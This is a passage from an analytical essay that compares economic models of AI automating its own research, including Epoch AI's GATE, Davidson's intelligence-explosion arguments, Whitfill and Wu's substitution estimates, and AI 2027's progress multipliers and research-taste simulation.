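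Users can represent a gradual gain in taste through the setting for returns to software research. Steadily improving taste lowers φ just as it lowers β, and a user can lower φ by raising the returns while holding λ fixed. But even infinite returns would only bring φ down to zero. That is equivalent to taste improving 2.8-fold by the time software reaches its ceiling if φ starts at the documentation's 0.112, or 19-fold if it starts at the paper's 0.32. A larger gain would need a negative φ, which is outside the ranges that Epoch AI recommends.

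The ceiling on software gains would limit the effect of taste. The largest training run at the start of the simulation is 10.8 orders of magnitude below the requirement for full automation, and better software can supply at most four of them. A taste multiplier would bring software to that limit sooner but have no effect afterward.

Leaving taste out is reasonable for a model of economic growth. Statisticians can measure research spending, at least roughly, but nobody has a good measure of taste. Measuring research in dollars also lets the planner weigh it against spending on chips or consumption. The planner's problem is already large, with five free choices a year over 160 years, and Epoch AI solves it by numerical search. If research became more productive as AI improved, growth might accelerate uncontrollably, and the search might have no well-defined answer. The *GATE* paper gives this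 kind of difficulty as a reason for omitting AI's effect on general productivity.

Because GATE treats research progress as a function of investment, it is of very little use for studying a software intelligence explosion. It probably also undervalues training. In the model, a larger training run helps only by letting AI do more tasks or do them with less running time. If smarter AI also ran better experiments, the planner would have another reason to train it early.

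### The default results

The launch article, Epoch AI's *GATE: Modeling the trajectory of AI and automation* (2025), reports that in the model, world economic growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year while automation is under way. Investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level when the article was published. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, the hosts report that the world economy grows by 23% in 2027 in the default scenario.

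Epoch AI calls some of these results unrealistic. With the default settings, the planner immediately invests 20% of world output in AI, nearly $20 trillion a year, whereas the model's estimate of actual spending on compute in 2024 is about $200 billion. The planner can do this because the model doesn't require investors to persuade a board or wait for proof that automation will be profitable.

It is hard to say how much the R&D parameters change these results. Epoch AI lists the returns to hardware and software research among the most influential parameters, along with the training requirement for full automation and the compute gap. It bases this on experience with the model and promises a sensitivity analysis, but gives no figures. According to the launch article, though, even with modest returns to research, the world can gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two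 decades.

That result is less surprising given that some routes to automation need no research. Letting AI run for longer can make up for as much as 2.5 of the missing 10.8 orders of magnitude. The compute available for running AI in 2025 is about 200 times what the largest training run used, so diverting a year of it to training would supply another 2.3 orders of magnitude, and buying more chips would add to that. The result also depends on the assumption that AI can do every task once it has enough effective compute.

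Small differences between runs may not be meaningful. Epoch AI warns that the numerical search can settle on a wrong answer, and advises users to change the parameters slightly and check whether a strange result persists. It says the output depends on the model's assumptions and is more useful for general patterns than for specific numbers.

### Criticism and the limits of the model

Epoch AI commissioned comments on GATE from outside economists and other readers before revising it. In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub praised GATE's treatment of hardware and software and recommended publication. His main criticism was that GATE holds ρ constant. AI that now does routine work for experienced staff may later supervise or replace them, and he thought a changing ρ could alter many of the model's qualitative predictions. This criticism concerns the production side, but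 the research side has the same weakness, since θ, λ and φ also stay constant while AI goes from doing a tenth of all tasks to all of them.

Golub also asked how the conclusions would change if software efficiency growth turned out to be "logistic curves masquerading as exponential", meaning growth that looks steady now but will level off. GATE's ceiling already produces a curve of roughly this shape. Where the curve levels off remains an open question, and Epoch AI's documentation considers ceilings from 100 to 10^12.

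Golub wanted more work on how the planner's choices differ from those of real investors. The R&D wedge reflects the assumption that companies do too little research because rivals share the benefits. He pointed out that they might do too much, since some of the harm from AI would fall on others.

Epoch AI says that GATE is likely to predict poorly near and after full automation. In the model, once AI can do every task that people do, further training has almost no value and the compute devoted to it falls to zero. In reality, companies might keep training AI to do things that no person can, such as choosing experiments better than the best human researcher does.

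## Software intelligence explosion models: can better-chosen experiments replace compute?

In GATE, a planner who runs short of compute can buy more. Models of a software intelligence explosion instead hold the stock of chips fixed, to test whether AI researchers could keep accelerating progress through better software alone. Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that they could, because the feedback from AI improving AI might outweigh the growing difficulty of research.

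Their analysis set ρ, the substitution parameter in the CES function, to zero. At that value, a shortage of compute slows research but never imposes a hard limit on its speed. Davidson later called a compute bottleneck the best objection to an explosion, and he defended a weaker version of the assumption in Forethought's article. Much of that defence concerns research taste, because a lab that cannot buy more chips has to get more out of the experiments its existing chips can run.

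### The ceiling on speed

The CES function from the first section adds a compute term, α K^ρ, to a labour term, (1−α) L^ρ, and raises the sum to the power 1/ρ. When the inputs are complements, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour, L, grows. With unlimited labour, only the term for experiment compute, K, is left, and research effort, F, reaches its ceiling:

F_max = α^(1/ρ) × K

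If L and K both start at 1, so does F, and the largest possible speedup on the original chips is α^(1/ρ). With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, this is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7. The table gives the speedup for different amounts of labour, without accounting for the growing difficulty of research.

| Cognitive labour, as a multiple of the start | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
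| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

Epoch AI has used a value near −0.4 to argue against an explosion. In a passage that Forethought quotes, it cited Oberfield and Raval's estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. It concluded that complementarity this strong would end a software explosion before efficiency rose tenfold.

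Davidson was unsure how Epoch AI had arrived at that figure, but the law of motion gives something close to it. The law divides research effort by S^β, where S is software efficiency. If research effort can rise at most 5.7-fold and β is 0.8, progress is no faster than it was before automation once S has risen about ninefold. With ρ at −0.2, S reaches that point after a 76-fold rise.

The ceiling also depends heavily on α, which gets much less attention. α is the percentage by which research effort rises when compute rises by 1% at the balanced starting point. Davidson sets it at one half. With ρ at −0.2, an α of 0.3 would raise the ceiling from 32 to about 410, and an α of 0.7 would lower it to 6. So two people who agree about substitution can still disagree about whether an explosion is possible.

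### Davidson's case for a higher ceiling

Davidson gives several reasons to distrust estimates from manufacturing. Economists usually measure what happens within a year or so of a change in the workforce, and longer studies find weaker bottlenecks. Forethought cites Charles Jones's explanation that when a factory suddenly doubles its staff, people get in each other's way at first, but the factory eventually reorganises to use them. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise a lab in days or weeks.

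He also finds a maximum speedup below 10 implausible in itself, and doubts one below 30. He bases this on thinking through what a lab could do with abundant cognitive labour, and on discussing it with AI researchers. The lab could run smaller experiments, design them much better, stop them early whenever possible, optimise every part of its software and come up with better ideas to test. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of testing an idea at a small scale, and has much less to gain from optimising every step.

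Some of his evidence is about researcher quality. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. The median guess was six times faster. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they are hard to reconcile with the manufacturing estimates. At a ρ of −0.4, no amount of extra labour produces a sixfold speedup, and at −0.2 it takes about 100 times the labour.

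Davidson's most important argument is that research needs experiments, and compute matters only because it is needed to run them. Better algorithms let a lab run more experiments on the same chips. If the numbers of useful experiments and AI researchers both rise in proportion to software efficiency (S), neither input stays fixed. Research effort then rises in proportion to S without a ceiling, whatever the value of ρ.

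A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are useful. A lab that improves its algorithms will also train a more capable frontier model, so its near-frontier experiments will need as much compute as before. Davidson answers that researchers may learn to extrapolate from runs that use a shrinking fraction of the lab's compute. He also argues that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years. The world can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than it once could, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

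The second answer is weaker than it looks, because the number of researchers grew over the same ten years and the extra labour could have hidden a worsening shortage of experiments. The first answer is a claim about research taste, since it takes judgement to know which results from small experiments will still hold in a large model.

Davidson mostly treats these arguments as a reason to move ρ closer to zero, but says one could instead leave ρ unchanged and count experiments rather than compute. The second option is a more natural way to represent better experiments. The ceiling is proportional to K, so if AI designs experiments that need a tenth of the compute, a ceiling of 32 rises to 320. Changing ρ can raise the ceiling by the same amount, but it doesn't show how much better the experiments have to be.

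Davidson says that the choice of ρ within his range of −0.2 to 0 matters little early in an explosion, when AI labour is ten to 1,000 times the human contribution. That is true at ten times, but at 1,000 times the speedups in the table already differ by a factor of three.

Davidson puts the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%. By an explosion he means effective training compute rising at least 100,000-fold within a year, with no new hardware. Even if software efficiency triples each year before automation, β is only 0.3, and unlimited labour arrives on the first day, a gain that large would take nearly three years with a ceiling of 32. Reaching it in one year would require a ceiling of about 93, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.15 with equal weights. Much of Davidson's preferred range for ρ would therefore rule out an explosion as he defines it, unless experiments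 also need less compute or become more informative.

### Greenblatt's objection to the symmetric formula

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raised a different objection in a comment on Forethought's article. The CES calculation assumes that labour and compute are roughly in balance today, and he thinks that would be an astonishing coincidence.

His example is a world with the same chips as ours but only one AI researcher, Bob, who is as capable as a median AI company employee but thinks ten times more slowly. Someone in that world could use the same formula with the same balance and conclude that billions of superintelligences would make progress only a few times faster than Bob. Actual AI companies already exceed that speed by a wide margin.

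The formula is also symmetric, so it limits the gains from extra compute as strictly as the gains from extra labour. If today's researchers had only a single abacus, the same reasoning would imply that giving them modern chips could make AI research only a few times faster.

Greenblatt roughly estimates that in the 13 years after AlexNet, the compute available for AI experiments grew by around eight orders of magnitude, and the labour working on frontier AI by three or four. If compute and labour were strong complements, either extra researchers would have been almost useless in 2012 because compute was so scarce, or compute would now be so plentiful that extra labour alone could bring an enormous speedup. Companies would also have spent a falling share of their budgets on compute as chips became cheaper, and he thinks they clearly have not.

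He suggests an asymmetric alternative, which one could write as

F(L, K) = g(K) × m(L)

More compute always helps, through g. Labour multiplies the result by m, which eventually levels off at a maximum that mostly doesn't depend on the amount of compute. m might level off because a lab already runs its experiments at the best size and nobody could design them better. On this view, the maximum measures how much better the best possible experiments would be than today's.

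Greenblatt doubts that the maximum is as low as 10. He imagines a company with OpenAI's resources whose employees think ten times more slowly, and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. If that company would make progress ten times more slowly than OpenAI, then a company with equally large advantages over OpenAI should perhaps be ten times faster. It would be odd if the gains from better researchers stopped at exactly the level of OpenAI's current staff. This argument relies on symmetry, not measurement, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks human researchers are already close to the limit.

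Davidson accepted that the history is strong evidence against complementarity between labour and raw compute. He thought it was weaker evidence if the second input is the number of near-frontier experiments, because that number has changed far less since 2012. He defended the assumption of balance by noting that companies pay very high salaries to top researchers while those researchers ask for more compute, so neither input seems worthless at the margin.

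### What data from AI companies show

Whitfill and Wu tested both versions, with raw compute and with near-frontier experiments as the second input. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their method relies on prices. If companies keep the cost of research as low as they can, then

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(wage/price of compute)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. A company with a σ of 2.58 would raise its compute per employee sixfold, and a company with a σ of zero would leave it unchanged.

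Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This makes labour and raw compute look like strong substitutes, with an estimated σ of 2.58. But near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. Companies kept paying for these experiments instead of replacing them with staff, which makes labour and near-frontier experiments look like complements, with an estimated σ of −0.10. The elasticity can't be negative in theory, but the standard error is 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for guesswork in the data, so the true value could easily be zero or somewhat above it.

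In the notation of the first section, the conditions for explosive growth on fixed chips are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 (substitutes) | λ > β |
| σ equal to 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | (1−α)λ > β |
| σ below 1 (complements) | β < 0 |

The last condition is very strict, because a β below zero means that ideas get easier to find as software improves, so even a constant human workforce would produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. The middle condition is also stricter than it looks, because when α is one half, the returns to research, r, must exceed 2 instead of 1.

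The near-frontier estimate has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu guess that research compute was always one third of training compute, which makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, so experiments per employee vary only with headcount. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed much. A constant error in the ratio would do no harm, so it matters little that their guess conflicts with Josh You's estimate, cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

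The compute version also has problems. Its headcounts include operations and product staff, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the change moved σ from above the threshold of 1 to below it. The near-frontier estimate was near or below zero in every variation.

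They use the regressions to argue for the near-frontier version. If raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not change the estimate of σ, but doing so changes the estimate a lot. This evidence is suggestive at best, since both versions could be wrong.

Whitfill and Wu treat all labour as equal in quality, so neither estimate is about smarter researchers. In their near-frontier version, better judgement would increase x, the factor for extrapolating from small experiments, but they hold x constant. Suppose x instead rises in proportion to S^m as software improves. Once labour is abundant, research effort is proportional to x, so the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(mλ−β). Progress then accelerates if mλ is larger than β, even though labour and experiments are complements.

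If λ is 1, x would have to double for every tenfold gain in software efficiency when β is 0.3, and rise more than sixfold when β is 0.8. The AI Futures Project's taste-only singularity is a related case.

Better judgement may not overcome some limits on extrapolating from small runs to large ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that pretraining algorithms improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 at small scale. If a method helps only in large models, researchers cannot learn its value from a small run. The paper adds that labs may have found such methods because they were scaling up. Researchers with fixed compute might look for methods that suit small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent.

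### Counting smarter AI as more workers

Forecasting a date or a speed still requires putting smarter AI into an equation. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden do this by converting quality into quantity. They measure an improvement in AI quality by how many extra AIs of the old quality, working in parallel, would help research as much. Gains in quality and quantity can then go into the same equation.

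They estimate about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into that time.

The AI Futures Project has objected that parallel workers are an unnatural unit for research taste. The next table uses the CES function to illustrate the problem. It shows how many times larger the workforce would have to be to match a given gain in progress from better taste, if labour and compute start in balance and α is one half.

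| Gain in progress from better taste | Equivalent workers if ρ = 0 | Equivalent workers if ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times | 12 times |
| 10 times | 100 times | about 800 times |
| 30 times | 900 times | about 2.7 billion times |
| 40 times | 1,600 times | no number is enough |

The conversion works reasonably well for small gains. For large gains, the result depends almost entirely on ρ, and gains above the ceiling can't be converted at all. For example, it is at least conceivable that a researcher could get 40 times as much from each experiment, but if ρ is −0.2, no number of ordinary researchers could match her on the same chips.

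The difficulty is less severe in Davidson and Houlden's own model, because it allows for compute bottlenecks by adjusting r instead of imposing a ceiling. Parallel workers are also a sensible unit for tasks that a lab can divide up, such as writing code. But the model's forecast still depends on how many extra workers a given improvement in judgement equals, and nobody has measured this for research taste.

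A more recent model avoids part of this conversion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI technology. More capable AI reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do, while more efficient AI gets more research work out of each unit of compute. Each effect has its own elasticity, so the model can be used to study AI that becomes more efficient without becoming more capable. The model deliberately leaves out bottlenecks in experiment compute and covers only the conditions under which AI thinking can replace human thinking, so it does not address whether better thinking can replace experiments.

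### Measuring the feedback directly

Whitfill and Wu also coauthored *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with Tom Cunningham and six others, which mostly avoids the dispute over substitution. It treats research effort as a combination of human labour, experiment compute and AI researchers, but doesn't commit to a formula for combining them. The paper argues that the returns to intelligence are too poorly understood to choose one. It focuses instead on the current strength of the feedback, which a lab might be able to measure.

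They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. With human labour and all compute held fixed, progress accelerates if

r × q × 6.5 > 1

Here q is the proportional gain in research effort from one extra point on the index. The 6.5 is the number of points AI gains when software efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). The paper sets r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. One extra point must then raise research effort by at least 15%.

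The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The authors believe the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, but they expect the return to rise as models improve.

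The comparison is sensitive to r. If r were 2, well within Davidson and Houlden's range, the threshold would be just under 8%, and the fourfold figure would pass it.

The paper includes researcher quality in a second, indirect route to q. The effective number of AI researchers is

N = inference compute × C^γ

where C is capability and γ (gamma) is the value of better AI relative to more copies of it. Older data on the trade-off between training and inference compute imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3. One point on the index is then worth 16–35% more AI researchers. Like Davidson and Houlden's method, this converts quality into a number of workers.

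The paper derives q from γ by assuming that labs divide their budgets efficiently. An input's share of research spending then equals its effect on research effort, so q is γ multiplied by the share spent on running AI researchers. With γ at 0.3, that share would have to exceed about half of all research spending for q to exceed the 15% threshold. With γ at 0.15, even the whole budget would not be enough. Spending on experiments lowers the share available for AI researchers, so the need for experiment compute can hold back acceleration even without an explicit ceiling.

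No public figures exist for that share. It is probably rising fast, at least at OpenAI, which reported in July 2026 that the fraction of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

The paper treats research taste mainly as something AI may lack. If AI cannot do the parts of research that require taste, a shortage of human researchers could hold back progress. The paper leaves a proper model of taste to future work, and its equations have no term for an AI that chooses better experiments than people do and so needs less experiment compute. A direct measurement of q would capture some of that gain, but the estimate of γ probably misses most of it. Running an AI for longer helps most when it can check its own attempts, but a lab often cannot check a research idea without running the experiment.

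The paper also cites an experiment by METR on how far spending on AI agents can replace better ideas. The agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Costs included inference and the chips for experiments. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human labour diminished much more slowly. METR's curve for the agents comes from a single run on one small model, so it may not apply to frontier research. But if the pattern is general, more work by the same agents is a poor substitute for a researcher with better ideas about what to try next.

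## AI 2027: a research-speed multiplier for each milestone

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and reaches superintelligence in under a year. In *Takeoff Forecast*, which underlies the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain why they think AI could improve that fast. They define four levels of AI skill and estimate directly how many times faster software research would go at each, which avoids the awkward step of converting one excellent researcher into a number of ordinary ones.

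The scenario doesn't match the forecast exactly. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the forecast helped the team space out the milestones, but that changing the speed of takeoff in the story would have taken so much rewriting that they made few changes.

### Dividing human-only years by a multiplier

The forecast starts from a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best coder but 30 times faster. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, using 5% of its compute. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all of AI research, including research taste. A superintelligent AI researcher has a lead over the best human researcher that is twice as large, on a logarithmic scale, as the best researcher's lead over the company's median one. Artificial superintelligence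 has a comparable lead over the best human professionals at every cognitive task.

For each gap between milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers would take to cross it with no help from the new AI and no new chips. They also estimate the AI R&D uplift, which they call the progress multiplier. If one week of research with AI achieves as much as five weeks without it, the multiplier is 5.

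At a constant multiplier M, a gap of H human-only years would take H/M years. But AI keeps improving while it crosses the gap, so the forecast raises the multiplier exponentially from its value at the first milestone, M₁, to its value at the next, M₂. The calendar time is then

H × (1/M₁ − 1/M₂) ÷ ln(M₂/M₁)

For the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher, H is 4 and the multiplier goes from 5 to 25, so the formula gives 0.4 years. The simulation gives a median of 0.3 years because it includes a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. For the other two steps, the formula gives the published medians.

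| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only years to the next | Calendar years to the next | Median date | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4, or none (15% chance) | 0.3 | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | 0.3 | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | 0.16 | November 2027 | November 2027 |
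| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | | April 2028 | December 2027 |

Using the median estimates, AI does 118 years of human research in about nine months. The median date for superintelligence is later than this pace implies because the simulated times have long tails on the slow side. The 80% interval runs from June 2027 to after 2100. That range is too narrow in one respect, because the simulation varies how long humans alone would take but gives each multiplier a single value.

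A good estimate of the human-only years also accounts for the growing difficulty of research, because later ideas are harder for people to find too.

Good estimates are hard to get, though. Lifland told AXRP that this was probably the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to phrase the question. To get the 19 years, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that researchers will have done about ten years of work, at the 2025 pace, by the time AI matches OpenBrain's median researcher, and that people would need another five years to get from there to a superhuman researcher. Those five years multiply the cumulative total by 1.5. A superintelligent researcher is two more gaps of that size away, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, from 15 years to about 34, which is 19 more years of work. If the first gap were ten years instead of five, the same calculation would give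 60 years.

This calculation implies that each doubling of cumulative research doubles the value of an AI's labour about four times. Kokotajlo and Lifland call this number r and compare it with Davidson's much lower estimates, although Davidson's r counts doublings of software efficiency instead. They think efficiency measurements miss much of the gain from new capabilities. They point out that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs.

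AI 2027 also includes estimates from professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch, who expected slower progress. Their median was 0.55 years for the step from coder to researcher and one year for the next step, compared with 0.3 years for each in the simulation.

### What faster coding can and can't speed up

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide software research into implementing experiments and selecting them, and they count interpreting the results as part of selection. They expect AI to master implementation first, because code is easier to check than a research idea.

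AI 2027 guesses that a superhuman coder would speed up coding about 100-fold. Research as a whole would speed up much less, because the project would still have to wait for experiments to run and for people to decide what to try next. To estimate the overall speedup, AI 2027 lists what a project could do with almost unlimited coding labour.

| Change | Effect on research speed |
|---|---|
| Giving most of the compute to the most important project | 1.5 to 3 times |
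| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Catching bugs, stopping runs early and using chips more fully | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Running more elaborate experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Blind spots that all copies of the AI share | 0.8 to 1 times |

The first row has the largest effect. If a company today gave one team all its compute instead of a fifth, the team might work only 1.5 times faster, because the chips would sit idle while the team wrote code. If coding took almost no time, the extra compute could make the team nearly five times faster.

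Together the changes give a multiplier of 5.8, which AI 2027 rounds down to 5. Part of this multiplier comes from more progress per experiment. Checking for bugs before a run means fewer runs are wasted, and testing several variables in one run yields more information. A modeller who multiplied the 5 by a separate factor for research taste would have to leave these gains out of that factor, because the 5 already includes them.

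### From superhuman coder to superhuman researcher

The main skill a superhuman coder may lack is research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that it lacks nothing, since people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI. They give a 25% chance that it needs new training environments that use no more compute than the old ones, which would take people about two years to build. They give a 30% chance that it needs environments that use more compute, and a 30% chance that progress depends on an unsolved scientific problem, such as AI needing too much data to learn research skills. They guess that each of the last two cases would take humans about five years to solve without AI's help.

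In the new environments, AI might have to predict the result of an experiment before it runs, or pick out the most promising breakthroughs of the past six months using only older data. Many such tasks have no easily established right answer, and Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that this could be a huge obstacle. They reply that much of coding has the same problem. It is hard to score whether a program does what a scientist had in mind, yet a superhuman coder must already have learned to write such programs. More broadly, they argue that most obstacles to a superhuman researcher in 2027 would also have prevented a superhuman coder in 2027, and they assume in the forecast that the coder exists.

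AI 2027 estimates the superhuman researcher's multiplier in three ways. One is to extend the list of speedups, including 2 to 8 times from using many researchers to improve taste and 1.5 to 5 times from the quality of each researcher. This gives a multiplier of 417, which AI 2027 rejects as too high. It acknowledges that this also casts doubt on its multiplier of 5 for the superhuman coder, which came from the same kind of list.

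Another estimate assumes that everyone at OpenBrain works 30 times faster, then adjusts for limited experiment compute. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers gave a median guess that they would progress 60% as fast with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 40% for frontier researchers, whose work depends more on compute. Staff who think 30 times faster have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thinking. Extending the 40% figure to a 30-fold cut, Kokotajlo and Lifland conclude that each hour of thinking would produce 22% as much progress, so research would go about seven times faster. The formula in their footnote gives 26%, or nearly eight times faster, but this difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the 40% guess.

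In the notation of the first section, this is a Cobb-Douglas function with a weight of 0.4 on compute. The speedup has no ceiling, so staff who thought 1,000 times faster would make research about 64 times faster. In the earlier example, with ρ at −0.4, the speedup could not exceed 5.7, which is less than the sevenfold speedup assumed here.

The estimate then multiplies the 7 by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best. Multiplying by a penalty for lost diversity, which the estimate puts at 0.25 to 0.95 as a wild guess, reduces the total to 26.

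The factor of 2.5 comes from a survey of eight AI researchers, which Davidson also used, about the speedup from having only top employees instead of median ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland conducted it between November 2024 and March 2025 among friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected a speedup of about 4 times, but the median answer was 6.25. They assumed that OpenBrain's actual staff, who include some excellent people, were already halfway between all-median and all-top staff on a logarithmic scale, so they took the square root of 6.25 to get 2.5.

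The remaining estimate starts from a March 2024 survey in which five current or former employees of frontier AI companies imagined 30 AI copies of each colleague working 30 times as fast. On average, they estimated that AI progress would be about 5 times its current pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this, because about half of the current pace comes from larger training runs, and multiply by the same 2.5 to get 24. They settle on 25 and find the agreement between the two estimates surprising. Both estimates use the factor of 2.5, so their agreement isn't evidence that the eight researchers were right about the value of talent.

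The employees also estimated the effect of individual changes, such as better debugging and smaller experiments. The product of these estimates averaged 14, almost three times their direct estimate of the total. This is another sign that multiplying many separate speedups overstates the total.

### Taste beyond the best human

Once AI is a superhuman researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland expect more coding labour to help very little, because hardware and waiting time limit progress. The multiplier can then rise much further only if AI chooses better experiments and learns more from them.

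To estimate the multiplier for a superintelligent AI researcher, AI 2027 uses a second result from the survey. Considering research taste alone, the eight researchers gave a median estimate that a company would progress 3.25 times faster if everyone had the best employee's taste than if everyone had the median employee's. A superintelligent researcher is two such gaps above the best human. Two gaps are worth 3.25 × 3.25, or about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. The further step to superintelligence is about 1.25 times as large as those two gaps combined, which would naively be worth another factor of 18. AI 2027 lowers this factor to 8 to account for an expected decline in returns to research.

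In the first section's terms, taste here multiplies the whole output, T × F(L, K). Kokotajlo and Lifland defend this choice against an argument from Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when part of it doesn't. If a tenth of researchers' time goes to something AI can't accelerate, the argument goes, research can never be more than ten times faster. They answer that better choices make the slow part more valuable. Even if half of all research time goes to implementing experiments and AI doesn't shorten that time, choosing much better experiments can still more than double the rate of progress.

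The answer is correct as long as much better experiments exist. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that experiment selection alone puts the limit at least 1,000 times above the best humans. They see no sign that returns flatten among top researchers, and speculate that a population of 1,000 Earths might include someone with ten times the taste of anyone alive. A heavy tail among humans suggests that the best researcher is below the limit, but gives little idea of how far below.

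The dates are not very sensitive to the exact value of taste. If the eight researchers had said 2 instead of 3.25, the superintelligent researcher's multiplier would be 100 instead of 250. With the same human-only years, reaching that milestone would take 0.41 years instead of 0.30, since most of the time passes while the multiplier is still fairly close to 25. If superintelligence's multiplier were still eight times that of the superintelligent researcher, the last step would take 0.40 years instead of 0.16. The two delays total about four months. If taste stopped improving at the human maximum and the multiplier stayed at 25, the same two steps would take more than four and a half years.

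### Running the best of T experiments

In early 2024, Lifland had tried to model how better taste produces more progress, which a factor of 3.25 per gap doesn't show. The simulation, takeoff_modeling_v2, follows a company's experiments one at a time, and *Pseudocode for the model* sets out the steps.

The simulation starts with a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. Each has its own times for design, programming, running and analysis, and its own expected gain in algorithmic efficiency. The program draws these numbers from lognormal distributions, so a few experiments are worth far more than the rest. A team with taste T picks T experiments at random and runs the one with the largest expected gain per unit of staff time. Each team can run at most three experiments at once.

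When a team finishes analysing an experiment, the company's algorithms improve by that experiment's gain. This raises effective compute, and the better AI speeds up the design, programming and analysis of later experiments. Better monitoring can also shorten how long experiments run.

Suppose, for example, that all experiments take the same time and the natural logarithms of their values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest log value among ten randomly chosen experiments is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of the ten is worth about e^1.54, or 4.7, times as much as a typical experiment.

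| Taste, T | Value of the chosen experiment, relative to a typical draw |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 26 |

Returns to T diminish quickly. Raising T from 1 to 10 multiplies progress per experiment by 4.7, but raising T from 10 to 100 multiplies it by only 2.6.

The published forecast assigns the same factor to each gap in taste, which in this example would require T to grow rapidly. If the median researcher has a T of 1, the best human, who is 3.25 times better, chooses from about five experiments. A superintelligent researcher, two gaps above the best human, would have to choose from about 3,000, nearly a third of the pool. This number depends heavily on how much experiments differ in value. With a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the superintelligent researcher would only need to choose from 16.

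T also captures only part of research taste. The teams know the expected gain from every experiment they consider, so a team with better taste just considers more experiments. Real researchers misjudge ideas and differ in how well they design tests and interpret results. In the pseudocode, T doesn't rise as AI improves, and experiment compute matters only through running times and the limit of three experiments per team.

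The simulation seems to have had no direct effect on the published numbers. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention it in an appendix as a promising approach they had not had time to explore in detail, and they don't use it to derive any of the four multipliers. The pseudocode is unfinished, with placeholders where the introduction and conclusions should be.

### Errors on the way to the superhuman coder

The progress multiplier also matters before March 2027. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when the superhuman coder would arrive, and they modeled AI as gradually speeding up research before then. Lifland put the superhuman coder's multiplier at 8.5 and Jurkovic at 5.5. Their April 2025 model had three faults in how it handled this speedup, and each made the predicted arrival too early.

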